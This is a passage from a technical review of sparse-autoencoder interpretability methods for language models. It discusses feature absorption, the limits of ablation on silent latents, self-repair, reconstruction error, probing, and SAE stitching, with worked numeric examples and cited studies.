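The Matryoshka SAEs had the most absorption for letters but, for families, the lowest mean absorption of the three ordinary designs. The same was true at an L0 of 60. TopK's score for families varied by 18 percentage points between training runs at an L0 of 120, so its exact rank is uncertain. Even so, an architecture that does badly on spelling may do comparatively well on other concepts, which a benchmark based only on first letters would not show.

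## What ablation shows and what it cannot

A projection share measures how much of a feature each latent carries, but not whether the language model uses that feature. Ablation can test this by removing something from the activation and measuring how the output changes. Switching off a suspect latent is one such test, but it can't work on a latent that is already silent, because there is nothing to remove.

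### Why ablating a silent latent has no effect

The argument has three premises:

1. Zero-ablation makes one change to the model's computation. It replaces the latent's activation zᵢ with 0, which subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation x.
2. A dead latent has zᵢ = 0 on every input in the window. An absorbed latent has zᵢ = 0 on the inputs where another latent carries its feature.
3. If x stays the same, everything that later layers compute from x stays the same too.

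Setting a latent to zero has exactly zero effect on inputs where it is already silent. This holds for every output measure, with or without the error term, as long as both runs treat the error term the same way. It also holds when a thousand silent latents are ablated at once.

Ablating a silent latent has no effect, whatever the reason for its silence. The "starts with S" latent is silent on both "dog" and "short", so its ablation effect is zero on both, even though only "short" starts with S. We therefore can't tell from a zero effect whether a silent latent is dead, absorbed or working correctly.

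The argument applies to one input at a time, and an average can hide the inputs where the latent doesn't fire. Suppose ablating the S latent lowers the output measure by 5 on the 95 per cent of S-words where it fires. The average over all S-words is then 4.75, which could also come from a slightly weaker latent that fires on every S-word. Under partial absorption, ablating the latent has a nonzero effect, but the effect is too small. In the toy experiment with varying strength, the general latent activated at 0.22 when its feature had a strength of 1.00. If the output responds linearly, ablating the latent would show only about a fifth of the feature's effect.

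The position of the ablation also matters. A spelling prompt contains several solved examples, and some of their words may start with S. If we ablate the S latent at every position, we may see an effect on the answer for "short" that comes entirely from ablating the latent on those other words.

### Mean-ablation switches a silent latent on

One reply is to use mean-ablation, which sets the latent to its average value z̄ᵢ:

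x_mean = x + (z̄ᵢ − zᵢ) dᵢ

Mean-ablation sets a latent to its average over the window, z̄ᵢ. If the latent is silent on an input, this adds z̄ᵢdᵢ to the activation, so the output can change even though nothing has been removed. For a dead latent, z̄ᵢ is zero, so mean-ablation has no effect.

Suppose the S latent fires on 5 per cent of tokens, with an average activation of 10 when it fires, so its overall mean is 0.5. Mean-ablating it on "short" adds a little of the S direction to an activation that already contains it, and the model may become slightly more confident in S. On "dog", the same change may make the model slightly less confident in D. Either result would show that later layers respond to the latent's decoder direction, but not whether the feature was already in the activation.

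Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zero-ablation, mean-ablation and similar methods on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the property under study and record a component's activation on each, a and a′. If we replace a with some value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its value between the two prompts, and −1 replaces its value with the one from the other prompt. With zero- or mean-ablation, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose, which differs from one prompt pair to another.

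Their experiments concern neurons and other directions in the model's weights, but the formula also makes sense for latents. If the S latent has an activation of 10 on "snake" and 0 on "dog", zero-ablating it on "snake" is a dose of −1, a complete swap. Setting it to its mean of 0.5 is a dose of −0.9. If we compare "short" with "dog", both activations are 0, so Δ is 0 and the dose is undefined, because there is no difference for an ablation to remove.

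The silent-latent argument may also explain why the letter-swapping experiment by Chanin and colleagues worked completely on some words and not at all on others. If the real letter's latent was already silent, setting it to zero had no effect, and the absorbing latent kept supplying the old letter. The swaps also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 of about 75 to 150. This fits that explanation, because absorption is less common in narrower and less sparse SAEs, but other causes of a low F1 score would produce the same pattern.

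### Ablating the latents that do fire

A better reply is to leave the silent latent alone and ablate the others. If one of them carries the missing feature, removing it should damage the model's answer. The procedure for one word is:

1. Run the SAE on the activation at the word and add the error term back, so that the model's output stays the same.
2. Record the output measure m.
3. Set one latent's activation at the word to zero and compute m again.
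4. Subtract the new value from the old one. A positive effect means that the latent supported the correct answer.
5. Restore the latent and repeat with the next one.

For spelling, Chanin and colleagues compare the score for the correct letter with the average score for the other 25:

m = g[y] − (1/25) Σ g[l], summed over all letters l other than y

Here g contains the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, and y is the correct letter. Lowering all 26 letter scores equally leaves m unchanged. An alternative subtracts the highest wrong score instead of the average. If an ablation raises the score for the wrong letter T by 5 on a single word and changes nothing else, the average version falls by only 0.2, while the alternative falls by 5 if T was already the highest wrong letter. But on layers 0 to 3 of Gemma 2 2B, the two versions produced nearly identical curves of absorption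 rate against L0, with slightly lower rates for the average version.

Step 1 keeps the error term, so ablating latents does not remove any S direction in that term. If the error term contains most of the feature, no latent will have a large effect when ablated, and the procedure will correctly find no proxy.

Exact ablation needs one run of the model per latent. Here the silent-latent argument saves work, since in an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 only about 59 latents per word need a run. Over thousands of words this is still slow, so Chanin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which estimates the effect from the slope of m:

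effect ≈ zᵢ × (average of ∂m/∂zᵢ along a path from zero to the actual activations)

If only one latent changes along the path, the exact average gives the exact ablation effect. A version that takes less compute scales all latents up from zero together and estimates all their effects at once, but these estimates can differ from the effects of ablating each latent alone. For example, if two latents both have an activation of 1 and either is enough for full confidence, then m is z₁ + z₂, capped at 1. Ablating either one alone leaves m at 1. On the shared path, m reaches 1 at the halfway point and stays there, so each latent gets a score of 0.5.

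The factor zᵢ makes the estimate zero for every silent latent, as with exact ablation. The slope can be nonzero, but it measures the effect of switching the latent on slightly, so it has the same limitation as mean-ablation.

### The case of "short"

In the layer 3 SAE where Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example, latent 6510 is the main latent for words that start with S, and latent 1085 fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT". In a prompt with a series of words that start with S, latent 6510 fires on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead.

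Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so the two latents add similar amounts of that direction.

Ablating latent 1085 lowers m by more than 6, while every other latent has an effect well below 0.5. Logits are logarithms of relative probabilities, so a drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter. Latent 6510's effect is necessarily zero. Someone who tested only latent 6510 might conclude that the model doesn't use "starts with S" on this word.

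There is another possible explanation for latent 1085's effect. The latent identifies the whole word, so the model might lose the letter just because it no longer knows which word it is spelling. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the S probe direction u from the latent's decoder direction before ablating it:

d′ = d − (d · u) u

Subtracting z d′ removes everything the latent writes except its S component, and this no longer had a significant effect on spelling. The S component accounts for only 0.12² ≈ 1.4 per cent of the decoder direction's squared length, so the ablation removed almost everything the latent had written, and the model could still name the letter. This is strong evidence that the model uses the S direction on this word. A useful further check would be to remove only the S component and see whether the effect of 6 returns.

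We could also use the same projected direction to investigate why the latent is silent. The standard procedure computes all activations before the ablation, so removing one latent never switches another on. Instead, we could subtract z d′ from x and run the encoder again. In the toy model of full absorption, removing f₂ from f₁ + f₂ leaves f₁, and the general latent's activation goes from 0 to 1. If the general feature had been absent, the latent would have stayed at 0. The result would be less clear in a real SAE, because its directions overlap and d′ may contain more than the word's own direction. Still, unlike ordinary ablation, this test could distinguish a latent that another feature suppresses from one whose feature is absent.

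### The original absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a rule and applied it to the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The rate is

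absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe correctly classifies as positive

If a letter has more than 200 missed words, the test uses a random sample of 200. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words beginning with S and the main latents miss 300 of them. If 40 of the 200 sampled words pass the rule, the estimate for all 300 is 60, and the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 per cent.

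They chose the required lead of 1.0 by inspecting examples, and reported that any value between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. With this rule they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely by letter but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

Requiring the largest ablation effect to exceed the second largest by a set margin can exclude words with several strong proxies. A word whose two proxies have effects of 3.0 and 2.5 fails because the gap is only 0.5. A word with a single proxy passes if that proxy has an effect of 1.2 and the next latent has an effect of 0.1, although the model depends on this proxy much less than on either of the other two.

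The rule could also overcount absorption, because it omits the projection step that made the case of "short" convincing. A latent might have a large effect only because it identifies the word, and a cosine similarity just above 0.025 can easily arise by chance. Repeating the projection for a random sample of the words counted as absorbed would show how often the rule overcounts.

### Late layers and unsuitable tasks

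Ablating a latent can also have no effect, even though the latent fires and carries the feature, because the model has already used the information. Chanin and colleagues replaced activations at different layers and positions in a sample prompt and found that Gemma 2 2B moves information about the first letter to another position at around layer 18. They therefore measure the absorption rate only in layers 0 to 17, which leaves out the last 8 of the model's 26 layers. They expect absorption to continue in those layers, where one can still look for it with projection shares.

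The model must also be able to do the task. When Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B with ten solved examples per prompt, it named first letters accurately for tokens of all lengths, but spelled whole tokens less accurately as they got longer. An ablation test for later letters would therefore be unreliable on long tokens. If the model gives the wrong answer before ablation, a small effect may mean only that the model wasn't using the feature for this task.

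### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also compensate for what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. The compensation was incomplete and noisy, and it varied between heads. A small set of neurons that erase the output of earlier components explains some of it.

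Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They were already opposing the ablated component, and the ablation removes what they were opposing. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution of other directions downstream. For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution followed a sloping line:

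contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose from before, γ is the slope and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. In 52 of the 68 cases γ was negative, so the direction worked against the main neurons in the undamaged model, and this opposition weakened as the main signal did. Lines fitted at three doses predicted contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also describes layers that correct earlier ones during ordinary processing, several times on nearly every token.

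The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected directions connected with words for truth and falsehood. But the explanation affects how we should interpret an ablation effect. Suppose an absorbing latent adds 8 to m directly, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 3. Ablating the latent removes both contributions, so the measured effect is 5, which is the latent's correct total effect, although its direct effect is 8. If an inactive backup instead switches on after the ablation and adds 3, the measured effect is also 5, but the latent was contributing 8 in the intact model. We can't distinguish these two cases from the ablation alone.

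Compensation of either kind can hide absorption by shrinking the measured effect. For example, an effect that shrinks from 1.3 to 0.9 no longer meets the required lead of 1.0. The effect for "short" exceeds 6, so it is not a borderline case.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses compensation by removing the main components first and then looking for others that have become important. We could do the same with latents by ablating the strongest proxy and remeasuring the effects of the rest. In the example where either of two latents is enough for full confidence, ablating either one alone has no effect, but once one is gone, ablating the other has an effect of 1. Ablating the main latent still has no effect, however many others we remove.

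### Large effects from broken cancellation

A large ablation effect can mislead too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few coordinates of the activation are extremely large. In the most affected models, a single direction accounts for at least 93 per cent of the variance. A TopK SAE can represent that direction with one latent, or with several latents whose other components cancel out.

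Suppose the activation is 100v, where v is the dominant direction, and let w be a direction perpendicular to v. Two latents with decoder directions (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2 reconstruct the activation exactly when each latent's value is about 70.7. Ablating the first leaves 50v − 50w. This removes half of the v component and introduces a large w component that was not in the original activation.

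Delisle and Tan found that the unwanted component caused most of the harm. In four models, they removed only the part of each important latent perpendicular to the dominant direction. This reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average harm from removing the whole latent.

Which latents share the dominant direction depends on the SAE's random initialization. In five models, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another SAE trained on the same data. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have lacked a match.

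The type of ablation also affects the result. Delisle and Tan replaced each latent's activations with values from elsewhere in the data. When they did this at every token, which also switches silent latents on, only 4 per cent of the top 50 latents on GPT-2 had a match in another SAE. The figure was 83 per cent when they replaced activations only where the latent was already firing. On Pythia-1.4B, this restricted version gave only 27.5 per cent, so changing the ablation method doesn't reliably solve the problem.

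This problem probably doesn't affect the case of "short". Gemma 2 2B was one of the two least affected models, with matches for 87 per cent of its top 50 latents. The projection experiment is also evidence against the problem here, because removing everything except the S component did little harm. In a more affected model, we would need to do the same follow-up on a latent with a large ablation effect before counting it as a proxy.

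### A search for shared effects without labels

All the tests so far need a labelled feature. A possible test without labels is to look for pairs of latents that have similar effects when ablated but don't fire on the same tokens. Under full absorption, a main latent and its absorbing latent should fit this pattern, because both add the general feature's direction but they never fire together.

We can measure the effects of an ablation using a second SAE, trained on a slightly later layer or on the same layer from a different random start. We ablate a latent in the first SAE on inputs where it fires and record the changes in all the second SAE's latents as a vector. Suppose the second SAE has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S". Ablating the absorbing latent changes both, giving (1, 1). Ablating the main latent on other S-words changes only the latter, giving (0, 1). The cosine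 similarity between these vectors is 0.71 because both ablations change the "starts with S" latent.

The test fails if the second SAE has absorbed the feature in the same way. The absorbing latent and the main latent then each affect only their own counterpart in the second SAE, so their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of zero.

The test also performed poorly in a trial on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated. Others fired together on prompts written to test them, although they had not done so on about a million earlier prompts. Latents for single tokens cause a further problem, because a latent for "Barack" and one for "Obama" would never fire on the same token but could have similar effects without any absorption. The similarity scores didn't separate into two groups, and pairs that looked like absorption had both high and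 low scores.

The weak overlap in real SAEs may be part of the reason. If the effects in the second SAE are proportional to the "short" latent's two components, the latent's vector is about (0.99, 0.12) rather than (1, 1). Its similarity to the main latent's vector is then only 0.12, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Whether an ablation carries over to another SAE

If two SAEs trained on the same activations have different exceptions, ablating what appears to be the same latent in each may have different effects. Li (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, 2026) measured how often this happens in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different random seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched each latent to one in each of the other SAEs by the similarity of their decoder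 directions.

Li then ablated the two latents of each pair separately. If δ is the change in the model's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

output error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the test images. The ablation carries over if the error is at most 0.25. A second effect in the same direction as the first but only half as large would just pass.

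| Setting | Latents firing per image patch | Pairs with similar encoder and decoder directions | Pairs whose ablation carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 512 of 2,560 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 1,338 of 2,560 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 2,016 of 2,560 | 1,790 (70%) |

None of the 4,608 pairs with shuffled matches passed, and neither did any pair in which the second SAE had random, untrained decoder directions. Every pair that passed had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions, but 208 of the 512 such pairs in the first setting failed. The settings differ in several ways, so the table doesn't show whether depth, width or the number of firing latents causes the large differences in the last column.

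Li also calculated the error at the layer where the ablation takes place, before any later layer has acted:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two latents' decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across all patches, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. This error predicted the outcome at the output for about 99 per cent of pairs.

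The formula shows how much absorption such a test would tolerate. Suppose two SAEs each have an S latent with the same decoder direction and the same strength, and each misses a different 10 per cent of S-words. Both fire on 80 per cent of the words, so ρ = 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89, the layer error is about 0.22, and the pair passes. If each misses a different 15 per cent, ρ falls to 0.82 and the error rises to 0.35, so the pair fails even though the decoder directions are identical.

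Li tested whether several latents in the second SAE could together replace one in the first. Using a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents increased the number of successes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852 in the three settings. This suggests simple splitting doesn't explain most failures. The result is weaker evidence against absorption, because a weighted sum that uses a "short" latent for its S component also includes everything else that latent adds.

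The output error is undefined if the first latent is silent on every test image, because its denominator, Σ ‖δ‖², is zero. Li therefore included only latents that fired on at least eight images in each of two sets. But one latent of a pair can still be silent on an image where its match fires. Only one of the two ablations then has an effect, so comparing SAEs can identify inputs on which one of them may have missed a feature. We would still need a label or a probe to know which latent was right.

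## Reconstruction error and the search for migrated information

Suppose an input is labeled as containing a feature, but the feature's main latent is silent. There are three possible explanations. Other latents may carry the information, as in absorption. The information may be in the error term because no latent carries it. Or the activation may not contain the information because the model did not represent the feature on that input, in which case the latent should be silent.

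Splitting the projection into contributions from the latents, b_dec and the error term helps separate these cases. Suppose S-words normally have a projection of 10 on the probe direction, measured from the average for other words. If latents other than the main one supply 9 of the 10, absorption is the likely cause. If the error term supplies 9, the SAE has missed the feature. A total near 0 suggests the model didn't represent the feature, though the probe may be poor, or the model may represent the feature in a form no linear probe can read.

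Finding the information in another latent doesn't always mean that something went wrong. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents, which fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Each pair represents a single quantity, with one latent for positive values and the other for negative, so one should be silent when the other fires.

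### Why total error misses absorption

In the δ family of SAEs, reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption, so absorption can't be detected from the error. When k is fixed, absorption can lower the error. For example, suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 receives an input that contains three perpendicular features of strength 1: "starts with S", "short" and some third feature. If the SAE has one latent per feature, it can reconstruct only two of the features, so its squared error is 1. If the "short" latent also carries the S direction, two latents can reconstruct all three features, and the error is 0. Someone who compared the two SAEs by error would choose the one with absorption.

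Total error is also a poor way to notice that a feature has gone into the error term. The S direction makes up about 1.4 per cent of the squared length of what the "short" latent writes. Suppose an SAE lost a component of that relative size on 5 per cent of S-words, and S-words made up 10 per cent of all tokens. The average error would rise by

0.014 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00007

or 0.007 per cent of the average squared length, if all tokens have activations of similar length. Random variation between training runs could easily hide this. When Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds, a similar measure of unexplained variance had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points.

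Their work on massive activations gives a more extreme case. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, and the SAEs explain 99.96 per cent of the total. They still leave 33 per cent of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

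For Qwen, the error elsewhere is about 890 times the headline figure. In the Gemma Scope SAEs used for the spelling experiments, the two figures differ by only a few per cent.

Reconstruction error can also change a lot without a comparable change in what a probe can read from the latents. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for video clips. In one comparison, they froze the decoder at random values and trained only the encoder. The unexplained variance, measured on clip averages, was 42 per cent, against 9 per cent with a learned decoder. A probe on the latents identified which of 174 kinds of action a clip showed with 19.6 per cent accuracy when the decoder was frozen and 19.7 per cent when it was learned.

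### Stable error while units die

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report that error stayed stable while a large share of units died. They attached SAEs to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into a few numbers and redraws the images from them. During 50 rounds of training, they lowered k from 500 to 50. They repeated the experiment with an increasing L1 penalty in place of TopK, and used two sets of synthetic images, dSprites (simple black-and-white shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured scenes). The final results, averaged over three runs, were:

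| Images | Method | Dead units | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | TopK | 34.4% | 0.017 |
| dSprites | L1 | 41.7% | 0.017 |
| Shapes3D | TopK | 62.7% | 0.039 |
| Shapes3D | L1 | 90.6% | 0.040 |

At k = 500, only 1.2 per cent of units were dead on dSprites and 4.8 per cent on Shapes3D. A unit counted as dead if it fired on fewer than 0.1 per cent of the evaluation inputs. Stricter and looser cutoffs gave the same pattern.

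The most informative comparison is between L1 and TopK on Shapes3D. L1 left about a quarter as many living units, but their reconstruction errors differed by less than the variation between runs.

However, this is weak evidence about SAEs on language models. Roy and colleagues tested one architecture on synthetic images and measured error on the redrawn images instead of on the activations the SAE reconstructs. By their description, the VAE redraws each image from its own compressed numbers, with the SAEs attached as probes. If the images don't pass through the SAEs, every SAE unit could die without affecting the image error. The VAE also kept training while k fell, so it could have adapted.

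They also counted specialised units, which share a lot of information with one property of the image, such as shape. For dSprites, one table gives 1,188 of these at the end of training, but another gives 1,188 at the start and 328 at the end, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The study can't distinguish the three destinations because they did not trace where the information from the dead units went.

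### What the error term contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the error term has a lot of structure. A linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its length. We therefore can't rule out the error term as a destination for migrated information, as we could if it were random noise.

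Some of this predictable error could come from features that have no latent. If the SAE never reconstructs any of a direction u, the error's component along u is always x · u, which is a linear function of x. A main latent that misses only some cases produces nonlinear error. For example, if a latent reconstructs its feature perfectly above a strength of 2 and doesn't fire below that, the error along the feature's direction equals the feature's strength up to 2 and then drops to zero. Selective misses should therefore be more common in the half of the error that is hard to predict. Engels and colleagues suggest that this half may be fundamentally different, but predictability alone doesn't identify which features are in it.

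They also found that larger SAEs perform poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. A large error on a particular word is therefore weak evidence that a latent has failed there, because the word may be hard for any SAE to reconstruct.

A small reconstruction error can still contain information the model needs. A research log called *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes an SAE with k = 8 on Pythia-410M that explained 96 per cent of the variance, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by about 76 per cent. The SAE had trained on only 10 million tokens, and in follow-up tests on other SAEs, longer training greatly reduced the damage. Much of the increase may therefore be due to insufficient training.

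### Error after removing a latent

One could also remove a latent and see how much the error grows. Removing latent i from the reconstruction, with its decoder direction scaled to length 1, changes the squared error by

zᵢ² + 2zᵢ (e · dᵢ)

Removing a silent latent does not change the reconstruction error. If the error term has no component along dᵢ, removing an active latent raises the error by the square of its activation. The "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the main S latent does on other words, so removing it raises the error about 25 times as much, even though the two contribute similar amounts along the S direction. Most of that increase comes from the part of the "short" latent's output that lies outside the S direction.

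Broken cancellation, which can inflate ablation effects, can distort this measure too, as an example in an appendix by Delisle and Tan shows. Let the activation be x = av, where v has length 1 and a is positive, and let w be a perpendicular direction of length 1. Two latents have the decoder directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · w

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · w

When both have an activation of a/(2 cos θ), their w components cancel and the reconstruction is exact. Removing the second latent leaves

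x̂ = (a/2)v + (a/2) tan θ · w

The projection onto v has fallen by half, whatever the angle. The squared error is

(a²/4)(1 + tan² θ) = a² / (4 cos² θ)

This grows without limit as θ approaches 90°:

| θ | Activation of each latent | Error without one | Error without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50a | 0.25a² | a² |
| 45° | 0.71a | 0.50a² | a² |
| 60° | 1.00a | 1.00a² | a² |
| 80° | 2.88a | 8.29a² | a² |

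Above 60°, removing one latent causes more error than removing both. At 80°, about 8.04a² of the 8.29a² error lies along w, a direction absent from the activation. The latent looks indispensable by this measure, even though half of the v component remains in the reconstruction.

The result changes again if the remaining latent can readjust. Its best activation is a cos θ, which is about 0.17a at 80°. The error drops from 8.29a² to 0.97a², but the projection onto v also drops, from half of its original value to 3 per cent. The first error was large because removing the other latent left the component along w uncancelled. The second is large because one latent pointing almost entirely along w can't represent v.

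To look for cancellation, we can remove two latents separately and then together. Removing both increases the error by the sum of the separate increases plus 2z₁z₂(d₁ · d₂), a term that is negative when the decoder directions partly oppose each other. The test can't detect full absorption, because the main latent and the absorbing latent never fire together, so z₁z₂ is always zero.

Strong cancellation occurs in trained SAEs. For groups of latents that overlap with the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan took each latent's contribution outside that direction and divided the sum of the squared lengths by the squared length of the combined contribution. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with just below 1 for random groups of latents.

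### Probing the reconstruction and the error term

A more direct way to find the missing information is to train one probe on the reconstruction x̂ and another on the error term e, then test both on inputs where the main latent is silent. If only the x̂ probe succeeds, other latents probably carry the feature. If only the e probe succeeds, the feature is probably in the error term. If both fail but a probe on the full activation succeeds, recovering the information may require both parts. For example, x̂ might contain the feature plus unrelated variation that cancels when e is added.

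A probe on x̂ can also succeed when x̂ contains no S direction, because the probe may just recognise words from its training set. The test words therefore must not appear in that set in any spelling or capitalisation.

Probe accuracy also doesn't show how much of the feature is in the reconstruction and how much is in the error. Suppose the SAE shrinks every activation, so that x̂ = 0.9x and e = 0.1x. With rescaled weights, a probe does equally well on either part, even though nine tenths of the feature is in the reconstruction. This matters in practice because much of the real error term is a linear function of the activation. Once probes have shown that the information is present, projection shares can measure how much is in each part.

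Dokme and Vishwanath ran half of this test. They fitted a linear map from clip vectors to the vectors of text descriptions, then used each description as a search query and checked how often the top-ranked clip was a correct match. For DINOv2, which was trained on still images, this happened 4.6 per cent of the time with raw vectors and 5.4 per cent with the SAE's reconstructions. For VideoMAE, which was trained on video, the figures were 13.4 and 15.2 per cent. The reconstructions evidently kept the information this task needed. The error term e may also have contained a copy of it, but only a separate test on e could show that.

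### Frozen and retrained probes

Another approach is to train a probe, remove the latents it relies on, and measure accuracy again. Testing the old probe with its weights frozen shows how much it depended on those latents, while training a new probe on the remaining latents shows whether the information can still be decoded from them.

Suppose two latents each have an activation of 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise. A probe adds the two activations and predicts that the feature is present when the total exceeds 1.5. If we remove one latent, the total never exceeds 1, so the frozen probe never detects the feature. A new probe with a threshold of 0.5 gets every case right. The frozen probe failed because it depended on the removed latent, even though the remaining latent still carries the information.

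Dokme and Vishwanath trained a probe to recognise actions from an SAE's latents, froze it, then set the latents with the largest probe weights to zero. As a control, they zeroed randomly chosen latents. They compared a standard TopK SAE with a temporal one, whose training encourages the same latents to fire at the same place in consecutive frames. Both had 6,144 latents. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

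| Latents removed | Standard, top weights | Standard, random | Temporal, top weights | Temporal, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Removing ten latents from the temporal SAE nearly halved the probe's accuracy, but removing 100 reduced it much less. Other latents can't have taken over, because the remaining latents kept the same activations and the probe kept the same weights. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the recovery to interactions between latents with positive and negative probe weights. For instance, if two latents fire together with activation 1 and the probe gives them weights of +5 and −5, their contributions cancel, as in the two-latent example. Removing the first lowers the score by 5, and removing the second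 as well restores it.

We would need to retrain the probe on the other 6,134 latents to tell whether the ten contained information that the rest lacked. If accuracy returned to about 20 per cent, the information would still be in the remaining latents. If it stayed near 11 per cent, the ten would have held information about the actions that no linear probe could recover from the rest.

A retrained probe can also recover for reasons other than migrated information. Removing a latent that fires on most inputs shifts the probe's scores, and adjusting its offset may be enough to correct them. Refitting only the offset first would show how much of the recovery comes from this adjustment. The retrained probe might also use properties that only correlate with the label, such as the presence of a table in clips of things being pushed off tables.

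This second problem is hard to avoid with hierarchical features. Even if we removed every trace of the S direction, a new probe could still learn to answer S whenever the "short" latent fires, so here too the test words have to be new.

Amnesic probing extends retraining by repeatedly training a linear probe for a property and removing the direction it finds, until no new probe does better than chance. It then checks whether the model's behaviour has changed. If we start by removing only the main latent's direction, the number of further rounds roughly indicates how widely the information is spread. But each round may also remove other features that overlap with the probe direction, so we need to compare any change in behaviour with the change from removing the same number of random directions.

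### Moving latents between SAEs

Another SAE may have a latent for the feature that ours has missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed SAE stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The method inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked information that the new latents supply. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had most of that information, and the stitched SAE now adds it twice.

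If the inserted latent has activation z and decoder direction d of length 1, the squared error changes by

z² − 2z(e · d)

The error therefore falls only if the error term contains more than half of what the new latent adds. To test a silent S latent, we could add an S latent from another SAE and measure the change in error only on the S-words where ours doesn't fire. If the S direction is in the error term, adding the latent should reduce the error. Under full absorption, it should increase the error, because the absorbing latent already supplies that direction. An average over all S-words would not work, since our own latent already fires on most of them.

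The test assumes that the borrowed latent is clean. If it has absorbed parts of other features, it might reduce the error by supplying those parts. It could also be silent on the same words, in which case inserting it changes nothing.

Leask and colleagues tested GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they classified the larger SAE's latents by decoder direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs). Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce reconstruction error, while adding latents with a close counterpart tended to increase it unless they replaced that counterpart.

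One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". It comes from an SAE with 1,536 latents, and its nearest relatives in the SAE with 768 latents have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The mean squared errors were:

| SAE | "Make sure" latent silent | "Make sure" latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

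The smaller SAE has higher reconstruction error where the missing latent would have fired, which suggests that the feature is in its error term. But error also rises on these inputs in the larger SAE, which has the latent, so about half of the increase probably comes from the inputs being hard to reconstruct. Without this comparison, we would have attributed the whole increase to the missing latent. The same pattern held on average across the 657 novel latents in this pair of SAEs.

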